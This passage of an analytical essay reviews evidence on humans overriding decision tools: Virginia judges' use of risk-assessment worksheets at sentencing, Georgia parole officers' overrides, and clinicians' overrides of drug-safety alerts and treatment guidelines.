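The best field evidence on how judges use that freedom comes from Virginia. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) evaluates the two risk tools the state introduced in the early 2000s. Many of the details below come from a 2019 draft with the same title, and the rest from the appendix to the published article.

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, made people serve at least 85% of their sentences, and lengthened sentences for violent crime. According to *Assessing Risk*, the legislature feared that these changes would cause a fiscal "collapse" of the prison system. To free up beds, it aimed to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison and told a new sentencing commission to build a tool to find the safest ones.

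The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to see who was convicted of another felony within three years. The resulting worksheet, which courts across the state began using in July 2002, gives points for the type of offense, criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier terms behind bars as an adult add 9. On those two items, a 25-year-old who has never been locked up scores higher than a 50-year-old who has been locked up five times.

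The worksheet covers people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor fills it in and, if the score is below the cut-off, ticks a box on the cover page labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", just under the guidelines' recommended sentence. Diversion means probation or a shorter jail term for someone facing prison, and probation or another sanction outside jail for someone facing jail.

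A judge who goes outside the guidelines must explain why in writing. The box ticked for low scorers only widens the range of sentences that count as following the guidelines, so a judge who sends a low scorer to prison for the usual term is still within the range and doesn't have to explain the decision. Kentucky's bail judges had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation, though a couple of words was enough.

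The other worksheet covers people convicted of rape or sexual assault. The commission built it from the records of 579 sex offenders and introduced it in July 2001. It has three cut-offs, which raise the top of the recommended sentence range by 50%, 100% or 300%, so a range that ended at 10 years could end at 15, 20 or 40. This permits a longer sentence but doesn't recommend one. A judge who stays within the old range therefore hasn't overridden the worksheet, and only the nonviolent worksheet produces overrides in the strict sense.

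### Sentences on either side of the cut-off

Stevenson and Doleac first tested whether the box affected sentences. Like Albright in Kentucky, they compared people on either side of a cut-off, here those who just got the tick and those who just missed it. Their sample was 9,404 people who received a nonviolent score between July 2002 and June 2004. They checked that age, race, sex, prior convictions and recommended sentence did not jump at the cut-off, as they might if officials were fudging scores. People just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. With the longest sentences capped, the gap was 1.75 months (standard error 0.8) on an average of about 11.

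The advice mattered, but judges usually rejected recommendations to divert. They diverted only 44% of the people whom the worksheet recommended for diversion and gave the other 56% harsher sentences than it advised. They also diverted 16% of the people whose scores were too high for a diversion recommendation. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, which cites the study, gives 57% and 27% for these two kinds of departure, so the 16% figure is less certain. Judges also differed a great deal from one another. In Stevenson and Doleac's 2018 brief, the strictest judges diverted around 20% of low scorers and the most lenient almost 70%.

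Prosecutors made some of the overrides attributed here to judges. About 88% of felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and a plea agreement can fix the sentence in advance. The worksheet was available during the bargaining, and the judge had to approve the result.

### Before and after the worksheet

To estimate whether the tool kept more people out of prison overall, which a jump at the cut-off can't show, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in outcomes for eligible defendants after July 2002 with the change for ineligible ones. Using 64,675 cases, they estimated an increase of 1.0 percentage point in the chance of incarceration (standard error 0.8) and of about 4% in sentence length (standard error 2.3). The legislature had wanted both to fall. These small increases are statistically indistinguishable from no change, but the estimates do rule out a substantial fall.

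The most likely explanation is that judges also reacted to an empty box, treating it as a warning and diverting fewer people above the cut-off, even though the worksheet made no recommendation for them. In the 2019 draft, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

The share of eligible defendants with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 percentage points from about 12% (standard error 0.5 points), although moving prison time from safer to riskier people should still have reduced crime. The estimate is compatible with no change, or with a fall of at most about 0.3 points. Counting the three years from release instead gives a statistically significant rise of 1.6 points, but most of the other measures in the appendix show no clear change. The published abstract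 says only that there were no detectable gains in public safety.

One reason is that the score was weak. It reached 0.58 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is a coin toss, a little below the PSA's results in Fulton and Pierce counties. Stevenson and Doleac attribute this to the narrow group the worksheet covers, since it is harder to rank people who have all committed similar nonviolent crimes. A more complex model with many more inputs reached only 0.59.

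Judges also used the worksheet less as time went on. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and mostly indistinguishable from zero afterward. The share of low scorers who got a diversion fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the novelty wore off, or that judges tried the tool and didn't find it useful.

### Shorter sentences from a tool meant to lengthen them

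Judges also used the sex offender worksheet for a purpose the commission hadn't intended, to be lenient toward low scorers. The worksheet worked as planned at the first cut-off. People just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than people just below, and their sentences were about 34% longer. But Stevenson and Doleac found that, relative to other defendants, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated after the change, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Sentencing became more lenient overall because the reductions for low scorers outweighed the increases for high scorers.

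Sentences for sexual assault rose sharply. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, attribute the difference from rape sentences to the guidelines. The change raised only the top of the recommended range for rape, but for sexual assault it also raised the bottom, which discouraged leniency. Several judges told the researchers that a low score made leniency safer for them, as Albright proposed for Kentucky. The main alternative explanation is that the worksheet taught judges that these defendants were less dangerous than they had thought, but the worksheet only ranks people and gives no reoffending rates.

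### Young defendants

Judges in Virginia went easier on young people than on older people with the same score. In the 2019 draft, defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get a diversion than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. This was true for low scorers and for high scorers, who rarely got a diversion. In the appendix, the young defendants' sentences were about 23% shorter than those of older defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge.

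Even so, the tool made young defendants worse off. After its introduction, their chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points and their sentences grew by about 12%, both relative to older defendants. To simulate full compliance by judges, Stevenson and Doleac replaced the sentence of each person below the cut-off with the recommended diversion and repeated the before-and-after comparison. In the 2019 draft, young defendants' relative chance of incarceration then rose by 15 percentage points instead of 4.

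The published appendix has four versions of this simulation, because "diversion" can mean a short jail term and because the worksheet doesn't specify a sentence for high scorers. The table shows percentage-point changes in the chance of incarceration.

| Sentences | All eligible defendants | Under 23, relative to older | Black, relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| As judges gave them | +1.0 | About +4 | No clear change |
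| No low scorer goes to jail or prison; high scorers' sentences unchanged | −19.3 | +12.1 | +3.4 |
| As above, but low scorers facing prison get 12 months in jail | −7.3 | +7.6 | −0.2 |
| Low scorers as in the row above; high scorers get the average sentence for their score and guidelines | +4.7 | +11.4 | −2.3 |
| No low scorer goes to jail or prison; high scorers get the average sentence | −7.3 | +15.8 | +1.2 |

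The last two rows probably exaggerate incarceration. A group's average sentence is almost never zero, even if some members got probation, so this method assigns nearly every high scorer time in jail or prison. The largest figure for young defendants, close to the draft's 15, comes from one of these rows.

The age figures are also relative, because they compare young defendants with older ones. About 27% of eligible defendants were under 23. By a rough calculation from the second row of the table, incarceration would have fallen by about 23 points for older defendants and about 10 points for young ones if judges had followed every recommendation of diversion. Under the judges' actual decisions, it rose by about 4 points for young defendants. Judges were lenient to young people compared with older ones, but they rejected so many recommendations of diversion that more young people went to prison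 than if they had followed them all.

### Error or judgment about blame?

The judges' leniency toward the young may have been a harmful mistake. Young people reoffend more often, which is why their age adds so many points to their risk scores. Prison also seems to have prevented some crime in Virginia. In the draft, people just above the cut-off, who spent more time locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years than people just below it. That difference is larger than the 6-point gap in incarceration, so part of it must come from longer sentences or chance, and the effect wasn't clear for convictions. If judges were lenient with young defendants because they wrongly thought them safe, the later crimes are a measure of the harm done by the override, and better information should reduce it.

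Stevenson and Doleac prefer another interpretation, that judges understood the risk and considered young people less to blame. The law has long treated young people as less to blame. Every state has a separate justice system for juveniles, and several allow lighter treatment of adults up to 21 or 25. Under this interpretation, an override is not a mistake even if the defendant reoffends. A legislator may still think leniency leads to too much reoffending to be justified, but that is a policy disagreement that data on reoffending cannot settle.

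The scoring method gives this reading some support. Because youth adds so many points, a young defendant usually has a shorter record than an older one with the same total. A judge who cares about blame has reason to treat the two differently even if she accepts that they are equally likely to reoffend.

The researchers also tested whether judges departed from the worksheet because they knew something about risk that it had missed. They built their own score from more of the recorded facts, and it did not help predict when judges departed. Controlling for such a score barely changed the gap in sentence length between young and older defendants. This is only weak evidence against departures based on better prediction, because the new score was hardly more accurate than the original. The test also can't detect whether judges used facts missing from both scores, such as a defendant's manner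 in court.

It also doesn't show that judges knowingly accepted the extra crime. The worksheet gives a rank and a tick but no probability, and a judge has to turn several pages to find the number of points. A judge who never learned how often 20-year-old thieves reoffend can't really have weighed that risk. She may also have believed that prison makes young people worse, which is a prediction about the effect of prison that the score doesn't address. The draft found no sign of such an effect over seven years, but its estimates for defendants under 23 were too imprecise to be useful.

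Stevenson and Doleac think judges are also reluctant to jail young people at bail, so simulations such as Kleinberg's may overstate how badly judges predict. But that reluctance can't fully explain why judges do worse than the tool, since most of the mid-Atlantic judges also did worse within each age group. Comparing judges with the tool within age groups would be a fairer test at sentencing too.

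### Race

The worksheet doesn't use race, but among defendants with the same recommended sentence, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be classified as low risk. Earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the gap in scores. Virginia removed the questions about jobs and marriage when it revised the tool in 2013, and Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities afterward.

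They also found no evidence that the original tool had widened the racial gap in sentences across the state. Black defendants' sentences rose by about 4% relative to those of other defendants, but the standard error was nearly 5 points, so anything from a 5% fall to a 13% rise is plausible. In the draft, they attribute this to judges having already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before they had risk scores.

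The draft does report that, among the half of judges whose sentences jumped most at the cut-off, sentences for Black defendants became about 17% longer relative to those for white defendants. Stevenson and Doleac call this a red flag but hesitate to generalize from it, since their measure of each judge's responsiveness is noisy and responsive judges may differ in other ways. Full compliance might also have widened the gap. In the version of the simulation that keeps every low scorer out of jail, Black defendants' relative sentences lengthen by about 18%, but the other three versions show no clear change.

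Judges' departures also favored white defendants. Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than others with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. Some of that gap could reflect facts missing from the data, but no lawful aim of sentencing justifies treating defendants differently by race, whereas youth can reduce a defendant's blame. Other aims can therefore justify some of the patterns in these overrides but not others, and the same discretion allowed both.

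### What judges think of the worksheet

Garrett and Monahan surveyed Virginia's judges and found that a strong majority agreed in principle with considering the risk of reoffending. But only half said they always or almost always considered the worksheet, and 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience, according to the 2019 draft. One judge wrote of paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Some judges hardly knew the tool existed, which may be partly because they received almost no training in it.

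A strong majority also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. A judge can't send a low scorer to drug treatment if there is no program. Funding could prevent such overrides, which reflect neither bad prediction nor another aim. *Judging Risk* reports that diversion was more common where more behavioral health services were available. But this is only part of the explanation, since the 2018 brief also found low diversion rates in many of the most populous counties.

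Survey answers may not match behavior, and an experiment with 340 judges shows that a score can affect decisions in ways judges might not admit. Skeem and colleagues, whose abstract appears in *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice Decision-Making*, asked each judge to sentence a fictional defendant. The same risk information made incarceration less likely when the defendant was relatively affluent and more likely when he was relatively poor. In Virginia, by contrast, unemployed defendants got slightly shorter sentences than employed ones with the same score. Both results can be true. Unemployment had already added points to the Virginia score, so judges may have been correcting for it, whereas the experiment compared judges who saw the risk information with judges who didn't.

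### Parole officers

Parole officers can also override the scores that recommend how closely to supervise people after prison. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied people released on parole in Georgia from 2013 to 2015, whose scores from 1 to 10 recommended standard, high or specialized supervision. Among 8,352 people with scores near the cut-offs, officers chose closer supervision than recommended for 15% and lighter supervision for 11%. Within three years, police had arrested 55% of the first group and 63% of the second, compared with 62% of those whose officers followed the score. Using differences between officers, the paper concludes that harsh overrides reduced reoffending and lenient ones had no significant effect. This doesn't show that officers picked the right people, because closer supervision might have reduced arrests for anybody. The causal claim is also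 uncertain, because the paper says that its method relies on officers being randomly assigned to parolees, but also that they often aren't. The people officers supervised more closely than recommended had fewer past felony arrests than the others, but more violent convictions and longer prison terms. Like the bail judge who supervises a first-time defendant charged with serious violence, these officers may have been responding to how bad a new crime would be rather than how likely it was.

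## Justified and unjustified overrides of drug-safety alerts

A doctor who overrides a drug alert usually shares its designers' aim of treating the patient safely, whereas a judge who rejects a risk score may have an aim that the score ignores. Medical records are also much fuller than court records, so researchers can read a patient's file and decide whether an override was justified. They have done this for thousands of overrides, and the share they found justified ranges from almost none to almost all.

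### From the order to the alert

Most of the rules the software applies to drug orders are simple, and they often trigger alerts for orders the doctor has good reason to place.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes the allergy alert rules at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital. An alert fires when the ordered drug is on the patient's allergy list. It also fires when the drug is in the same class as a listed drug, like codeine and morphine, or in a looser group of possibly related drugs, like the diuretic furosemide and the antibiotic Bactrim.

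Interaction rules check orders against lists of drug pairs, such as the heart drugs digoxin and verapamil, which can cause serious harm together if nobody monitors the digoxin level. Dose rules compare the order with a maximum. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) studied the intensive care units of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where an alert fired when the dose was at least 5% above the daily maximum. Duplicate rules check whether the patient is already getting the drug, and they can misfire. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from two hospitals in Riyadh, where a doctor who wants 9 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, has to combine tablets of different strengths, so one dose can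 set off several duplicate alerts.

Kidney rules need a calculation. The kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so a normal dose can build up in a patient whose kidneys are weak. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, studied software that estimates how many milliliters of blood the kidneys clean each minute, using the Cockcroft-Gault formula:

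clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine)

Creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function, is calculated from age, weight, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The result is 15% lower for women. A 70-year-old man who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL has a clearance of about 45 mL/min. An order for the diabetes drug metformin would set off an alert, because the threshold is 50. If his next blood test shows a creatinine of 1.1, his clearance is about 53 and the same order would not set off an alert.

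Alerts also appear to doctors in different ways. In Birmingham, a box interrupts the order until the doctor accepts the alert or picks a reason for overriding it. The kidney software in Boston changes the doses it offers on the order screen and links to a list of alternative drugs. At the Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, the alert is a line of text that the doctor can ignore without clicking.

### Grading an override

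To grade overrides, researchers draw a sample and write criteria for each type of alert, based on published guidelines and clinical experience. Two reviewers, often pharmacists, separately apply the criteria to each patient's record and then settle their disagreements, sometimes with a third reviewer. For the kidney alerts, Cho and colleagues' reviewers checked whether the patient's clearance had been low for six months or had dropped only temporarily. They also checked whether the record supported the reason the prescriber had entered, such as that the patient had taken the drug safely before, and whether the prescriber had already tried a substitute.

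Reviewers who classify overrides as justified or unjustified judge whether the decision was reasonable, not whether it harmed the patient. A prescriber who had a sound reason but didn't record it may look careless. Most reviewers read only the records of overridden alerts, so they miss patients who went without a useful drug because their doctor followed a false alarm.

In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. This share and the override rate also vary widely within each type of alert.

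| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Old age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

These ranges are slightly too narrow, because Poly and colleagues also list an outpatient study in which only 12% of overrides of kidney-related alerts were appropriate. For duplicate alerts, reviewers judged at least 82% of overrides appropriate in every study that graded them.

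Some of the spread comes from which overrides the researchers chose to grade. The 0% for drug interactions comes from an intensive-care study that, judging by its title, concentrated on alerts that clinicians had dismissed as "inaccurate". But much of the spread comes from the alerts themselves. In the intensive care units at Brigham and Women's, reviewers judged 27% of kidney overrides appropriate in 2009–2011 and 87.5% in 2016–2017. Between those periods, the hospital switched from software that its own staff had built and pruned to a commercial system. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) examined the change. The number of alerts rose about fivefold, and many of the new kidney alerts concerned routine doses of potassium and magnesium, most of which doctors were right to ignore. A high share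 of appropriate overrides can therefore result from bad alerts rather than more careful doctors.

### An emergency department and 36 clinics

The value of an override depends on the alert. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied alerts in the emergency department at Samsung Medical Center between August 2019 and June 2020. Doctors placed 374,133 drug orders, which triggered 39,286 alerts, about one for every ten orders. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 of the alerts and judged only 28 (7.3%) relevant to the patient.

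Unusually, the sample included alerts that the doctors seemed to have accepted as well as those they had overridden. In many of the apparent acceptances, the doctor had dropped the order when the alert appeared and then placed the same order for the same patient within 48 hours. At least 155 of the 182 alerts that the computer logs recorded as accepted were really overrides. The override rate in the reviewed sample was 93%, compared with 62% in the group's earlier study, which used only the logs. Other studies that rely on logs may also undercount overrides.

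The 7.3% can't be generalized to all drug alerts, or even to all the alerts in this department. Park and colleagues sampled 20 kinds of alert that doctors often overrode, because they expected those to be the least relevant, and they left out drug interactions. They also reviewed up to 20 cases of each kind regardless of how often it fired, so an alert that fired 378 times counted for nearly as much as one that fired 2,125 times. The reviewers' agreement was moderate on whether an alert was relevant (a kappa of 0.47) and only fair on whether the doctor had responded well (0.28). Both values are well below the 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected.

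Still, the figure helps show what happens when few alerts matter. Suppose 70 of 1,000 alerts are relevant. A doctor who dismisses all of them unread makes the right decision 930 times but prevents no harm. A colleague who reads them carefully might heed 50 of the 70 relevant alerts but also 60 of the false ones. She is right only 920 times, but she does less harm overall than the first doctor as long as missing a relevant alert is more than 1.2 times as bad as changing an order needlessly.

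Reviewers approved of how doctors in Seoul responded to 353 of 382 drug-safety alerts and couldn't decide about 6 more. The doctors would have been right 354 times if they had ignored every alert. They did distinguish relevant alerts from irrelevant ones to some extent, since 13 of the 27 alerts they heeded were relevant, compared with 15 of the 355 they overrode. But they still overrode more than half of the relevant alerts.

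Cho and colleagues' study of 36 primary care practices in the Boston area had the opposite result. Over three years, prescribers received 4,120 kidney alerts and overrode 78% of them. Reviewers read the records for 289 of the overrides and judged only 85 (29%) appropriate. Most of those 85 involved a patient whose clearance was temporarily low or close to the threshold, like the man in the metformin example. Overrides were appropriate for 36% of renewed prescriptions and 5% of new ones. Prescribers most often explained that the patient had tolerated the drug in the past, but the records supported the override in only about a third of those cases.

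The hospital group had improved these alerts. An expert panel chose the drugs, and the designers switched off alerts for mild kidney impairment so that prescribers would take the rest seriously.

The next table compares three ways of responding to the alerts in each place. The Boston figures are rough estimates based on the assumptions that the reviewed overrides were typical and that every accepted alert was valid.

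| Response | Right decisions, Seoul | Right decisions, Boston |
|---|---|---|
| What the clinicians did | 92–94% | About 45% |
| Dismiss every alert | 93% | About 23% |
| Obey every alert | 7% | About 77% |

The reviewed overrides in Boston were probably not typical, because they came from 35 prescribers who had each received more than 20 kidney alerts, and prescribers in that group overrode about 90% of them. The true figure for all the practices may be better than 45%. But the gap between the two places is too large for sampling alone to explain, and it is consistent with the arithmetic in the first section, where the same habit of overriding does much more damage with a good tool than with a poor one, with which it does little.

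### Fatigue and reasoned rejection

Doctors and researchers usually blame high override rates on alert fatigue, the habit of reflexively dismissing alerts after seeing many irrelevant ones. But a doctor may also read an alert and override it because the patient has taken both drugs together for years. One way to tell the two apart is to check whether overrides depend on facts that a careful reader would consider.

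At a hospital in Birmingham, override rates for allergy alerts hardly varied with the severity of the possible reaction or whether the patient had received the drug before. Masud and colleagues counted 101,492 allergy alerts to prescribers in 2023, of which prescribers overrode 98.9%. They overrode 98.5% of the alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the ordered drug before, which is a good reason to override, and 98.8% when the patient had not. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often expect the alert and pick any reason from the list.

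*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Clinicians overrode only 37% of the alerts. The rate was 60% for patients who had taken such painkillers before and, by subtraction, about 4% for those who had not. It was also lower for patients with the riskier gene variants (30%) than for those with the milder ones (39%). These clinicians seem to have read the alerts, although a patient's earlier use of a painkiller doesn't prove that it is safe for them.

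The reasons doctors type give more direct evidence of inattention. In the Riyadh hospitals, 4.4 million alerts fired between June 2015 and December 2017, and doctors overrode 95% of them. They selected no reason for 38% of the overrides, and about two thirds of the reasons they typed were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". In the Boston intensive care units, Wong and colleagues found 15 overrides of alerts about apparent typing errors, such as an extra zero at the end of a dose. There is no clinical reason to order ten times the intended dose, so the doctors almost certainly hadn't read these alerts.

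In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians have too much information to sort useful alerts from useless ones. The other is desensitization, in which any alert loses its effect as people get used to it. The data covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013, with 326,203 drug alerts and about 1.3 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations.

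Clinicians were less likely to accept alerts when more of them came up and when more were repeats. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given one. Each increase of 5 percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a further 10% drop. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts had already appeared to the same clinician, for the same patient, in the same year. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer alerts, so busyness alone doesn't explain overrides.

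Ancker and colleagues found only weak evidence of desensitization. Of six new reminders they could follow over time, only one lost its effect after an early peak. It was a flu vaccine reminder, and later in the season more patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But in an earlier experiment they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

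Ancker and colleagues didn't review any records, so they can't tell which overrides were careless. After overriding a drug alert, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats, which fits reasoned rejection as well as fatigue. A doctor who decided in March that a patient can safely take two drugs together learns nothing from the same warning in June. The drop in acceptance with each extra reminder is harder to explain this way, because a flu vaccine is no less useful to a patient who is also due for a cholesterol test.

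Override habits also differ between prescribers. Nurse practitioners in the New York data were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, though both rates were below 1%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may have had less training in pharmacology and so trusted the software more. In the Boston kidney study, reviewers judged 22% of nurse practitioners' overrides appropriate, compared with 33% of physicians'. In the same study, 40 of the 584 prescribers received almost half of the alerts. The 25 heaviest overriders rejected 95% of their kidney alerts, compared with 79% for the other 10 prescribers whose records the reviewers read. The heaviest overriders' decisions were appropriate almost as often, 28% of the time against 32%, so a prescriber's override rate is a poor guide to how appropriate the overrides are.

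Bad timing is another cause identified in interviews. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, quotes a clinician who opens a chart with a specific goal and dismisses an alert about something else, even a patient's resuscitation status. Other participants reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

### Harm after an override

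Masud and colleagues, among others, repeat a warning that inappropriate overrides make an adverse drug event, an injury from a medicine, six times as likely. Poly and colleagues summarize the 2018 study behind this figure, which covered six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Pharmacists graded 2,448 overrides and judged 82% appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know the grades, then searched the patients' records for injuries. Among cases in which the patient got the drug, they found 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The ratio stayed at about six after adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness. Patients with inappropriate overrides also stayed in intensive care about two days longer.

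The link is strong, but it doesn't establish that the overrides caused the injuries. Of the 56 injuries, 52 were only possible ones, and most of the 56 were a QT interval above 500 milliseconds on a heart tracing. A long QT interval raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, but it isn't an injury that the patient feels. The reviewers considered the patient's QT interval before the drug when they judged an override. A patient who started close to 500 milliseconds was therefore probably more likely both to have an override graded inappropriate and to exceed 500 milliseconds afterward, regardless of the drug's effect.

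By a rough calculation, about 43 of the 56 injuries followed overrides that the pharmacists had judged appropriate, simply because those overrides were much more common. Eliminating every inappropriate override would therefore have prevented at most a quarter of the injuries.

Wong and colleagues' study of dose alerts in the same units is weaker evidence than it first appears. Clinicians overrode 93% of 1,525 alerts, and reviewers judged 89% of the overrides appropriate. The paper reports 5.0 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones.

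| | Appropriate overrides | Inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,259 | 159 |
| Patient got the drug | 791 | 20 |
| Adverse events | 10 | 1 |
| Events per 100 cases in which the patient got the drug | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Events per 100 overrides | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The 5.0% rate comes from one event in 20 cases, a patient with failing kidneys who became confused after a full dose of the antibiotic cefepime. If the true risk in those cases were the same 1.3%, the chance of at least one event would still be more than 20%. The paper calls the difference highly significant, but these counts don't support that.

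Only 20 of the 159 inappropriate orders reached the patient. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or other doctors may have caught the rest. Because several people handle a hospital order after the override, a bad override is less dangerous than a judge's mistaken release, which usually takes effect at once.

Harm was also rare in an earlier study by the same group. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that the study identified seven adverse drug events among more than 47,000 overridden alerts, and that these events were more likely after mistaken overrides. Poly and colleagues describe a clear case of harm after an override. A patient had a recorded reaction to the antibiotic vancomycin, but the clinician overrode the alert, entering that the patient had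 taken the drug before without a reaction, and the patient broke out in a rash.

All of these studies compare unjustified overrides with justified ones. None of them compares patients whose doctors overrode a valid alert with similar patients whose doctors followed it, so they can't measure how much harm an override causes.

### Departing from a guideline

Doctors can knowingly reject treatment guidelines, just as they can override alerts. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2022) studied guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The guidelines set out which patients should take blood thinners, which lower the risk of stroke but raise the risk of bleeding.

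Abaluck and colleagues searched doctors' notes for the first mention of a guideline to identify when each doctor began to use it. After that, doctors' prescriptions followed the guideline more closely but still often departed from it, so not knowing the guideline explains only some of the departures. The researchers then tested whether the remaining departures reflected better information about individual patients, and found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most of them.

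A doctor may have a good reason for an override that the data don't record, such as knowing that a patient often falls, which makes bleeding more dangerous. This is the broken-leg argument again, and as with the bail judges, the data can show that departures are poorly chosen on average without showing that any particular one was wrong. The trials behind a guideline may also not cover patients like the one being treated. *Are Guidelines Worth Following*, a 2025 set of slides by the same researchers, notes that trials usually exclude higher-risk patients and that guidelines often don't cover complicated ones. About 20% of people on Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for older people, have at least five chronic conditions.

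*A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) used Swedish records to measure adherence to 63 medication guidelines. Patients with no doctor in the family followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time. Doctors and their close relatives followed them 3.8 percentage points less often than otherwise similar patients. This is evidence that doctors' departures from guidelines are not mostly careless mistakes, because if they were, doctors should make fewer of them for their own families.

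Finkelstein and colleagues found that the gap in adherence between patients with and without a doctor in the family was larger for guidelines with a weaker clinical motivation, which suggests that some of it is informed disagreement. But they measured adherence, not later health, and doctors may be overconfident about their own families too. The gap is also small compared with the 46% rate of nonadherence among patients without a doctor in the family. Even sincere, well-informed departures from advice, which are probably common in Sweden, can be mistaken, as most departures seem to be for blood thinners.

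### Removing the false alarms

There is no sign in the latest figures that clinicians have started to heed more alerts. The Birmingham rate was 98.9%, and *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, published in July 2026, reports that clinicians overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in one system in 2023. The 98% includes pharmacists, who saw the largest share of those alerts, as well as prescribers.

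Masud and colleagues propose using the patient's own history to filter out allergy alerts. In Birmingham, only 9.7% of alerts involved the exact drug on the allergy list, and in 70% of alerts the patient had received the ordered drug before. They estimate that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts by presuming that these patients tolerate the drug.

The 52% figure is safer than the 70% because it includes only patients who received the drug after the hospital had recorded the allergy. The 70% also includes patients who last received it before then, and for some of them that dose may have caused the allergy. Even the 52% depends on the assumption that patients who got the drug again had no reaction, which the researchers did not check in the records. The filter's effect has also only been calculated from past data, and the hospital has not yet tried it on live orders.

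Other proposals would remove certain types of alert. In Wong and colleagues' dose study, 30% of the overridden alerts concerned continuous infusions, such as insulin, and reviewers judged all but three of those overrides appropriate. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the staff retired irrelevant interaction alerts. The drop was modest, but the pharmacists also had fewer alerts to read.

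Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs*, studied drug-interaction alerts that Boston primary care practices had screened to remove unimportant ones. Prescribers accepted 40% of these alerts. Among the prescribers who overrode the most, 68% of the reviewed overrides were appropriate. The inappropriate overrides included some for drug combinations that can cause sharp falls in blood pressure or damage the heart.

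The kidney alerts in the same practices had also been carefully pruned, but prescribers still overrode 78% of them, mostly without a reason that reviewers accepted. Where pruning is not enough, a hospital can use a hard stop, which blocks the order. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study, found that mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, compared with 1% for simple reminders.

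## Required reasons, hard stops and the legal right to overrule

A hospital can get almost any override rate it wants by changing how much effort an override takes. In the 2026 study of prescription review, mandatory alerts stopped nearly every prescription they flagged, but that doesn't show how many of those prescriptions were wrong.

Suppose doctors override 100 alerts and have good reason in 60 cases. The hospital starts requiring them to phone a pharmacist first, and only 40 overrides remain. If doctors call when they are sure, and are usually right when they are sure, perhaps 38 of the 40 are justified, so the rule has prevented 38 bad overrides and 22 good ones. If they call when they happen to have time, only 24 of the 40 are justified, so the rule has prevented 24 bad overrides and 36 good ones, even though the override rate is the same.

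### From a click to a phone call

The designs differ mainly in what the clinician has to do to get past the alert.

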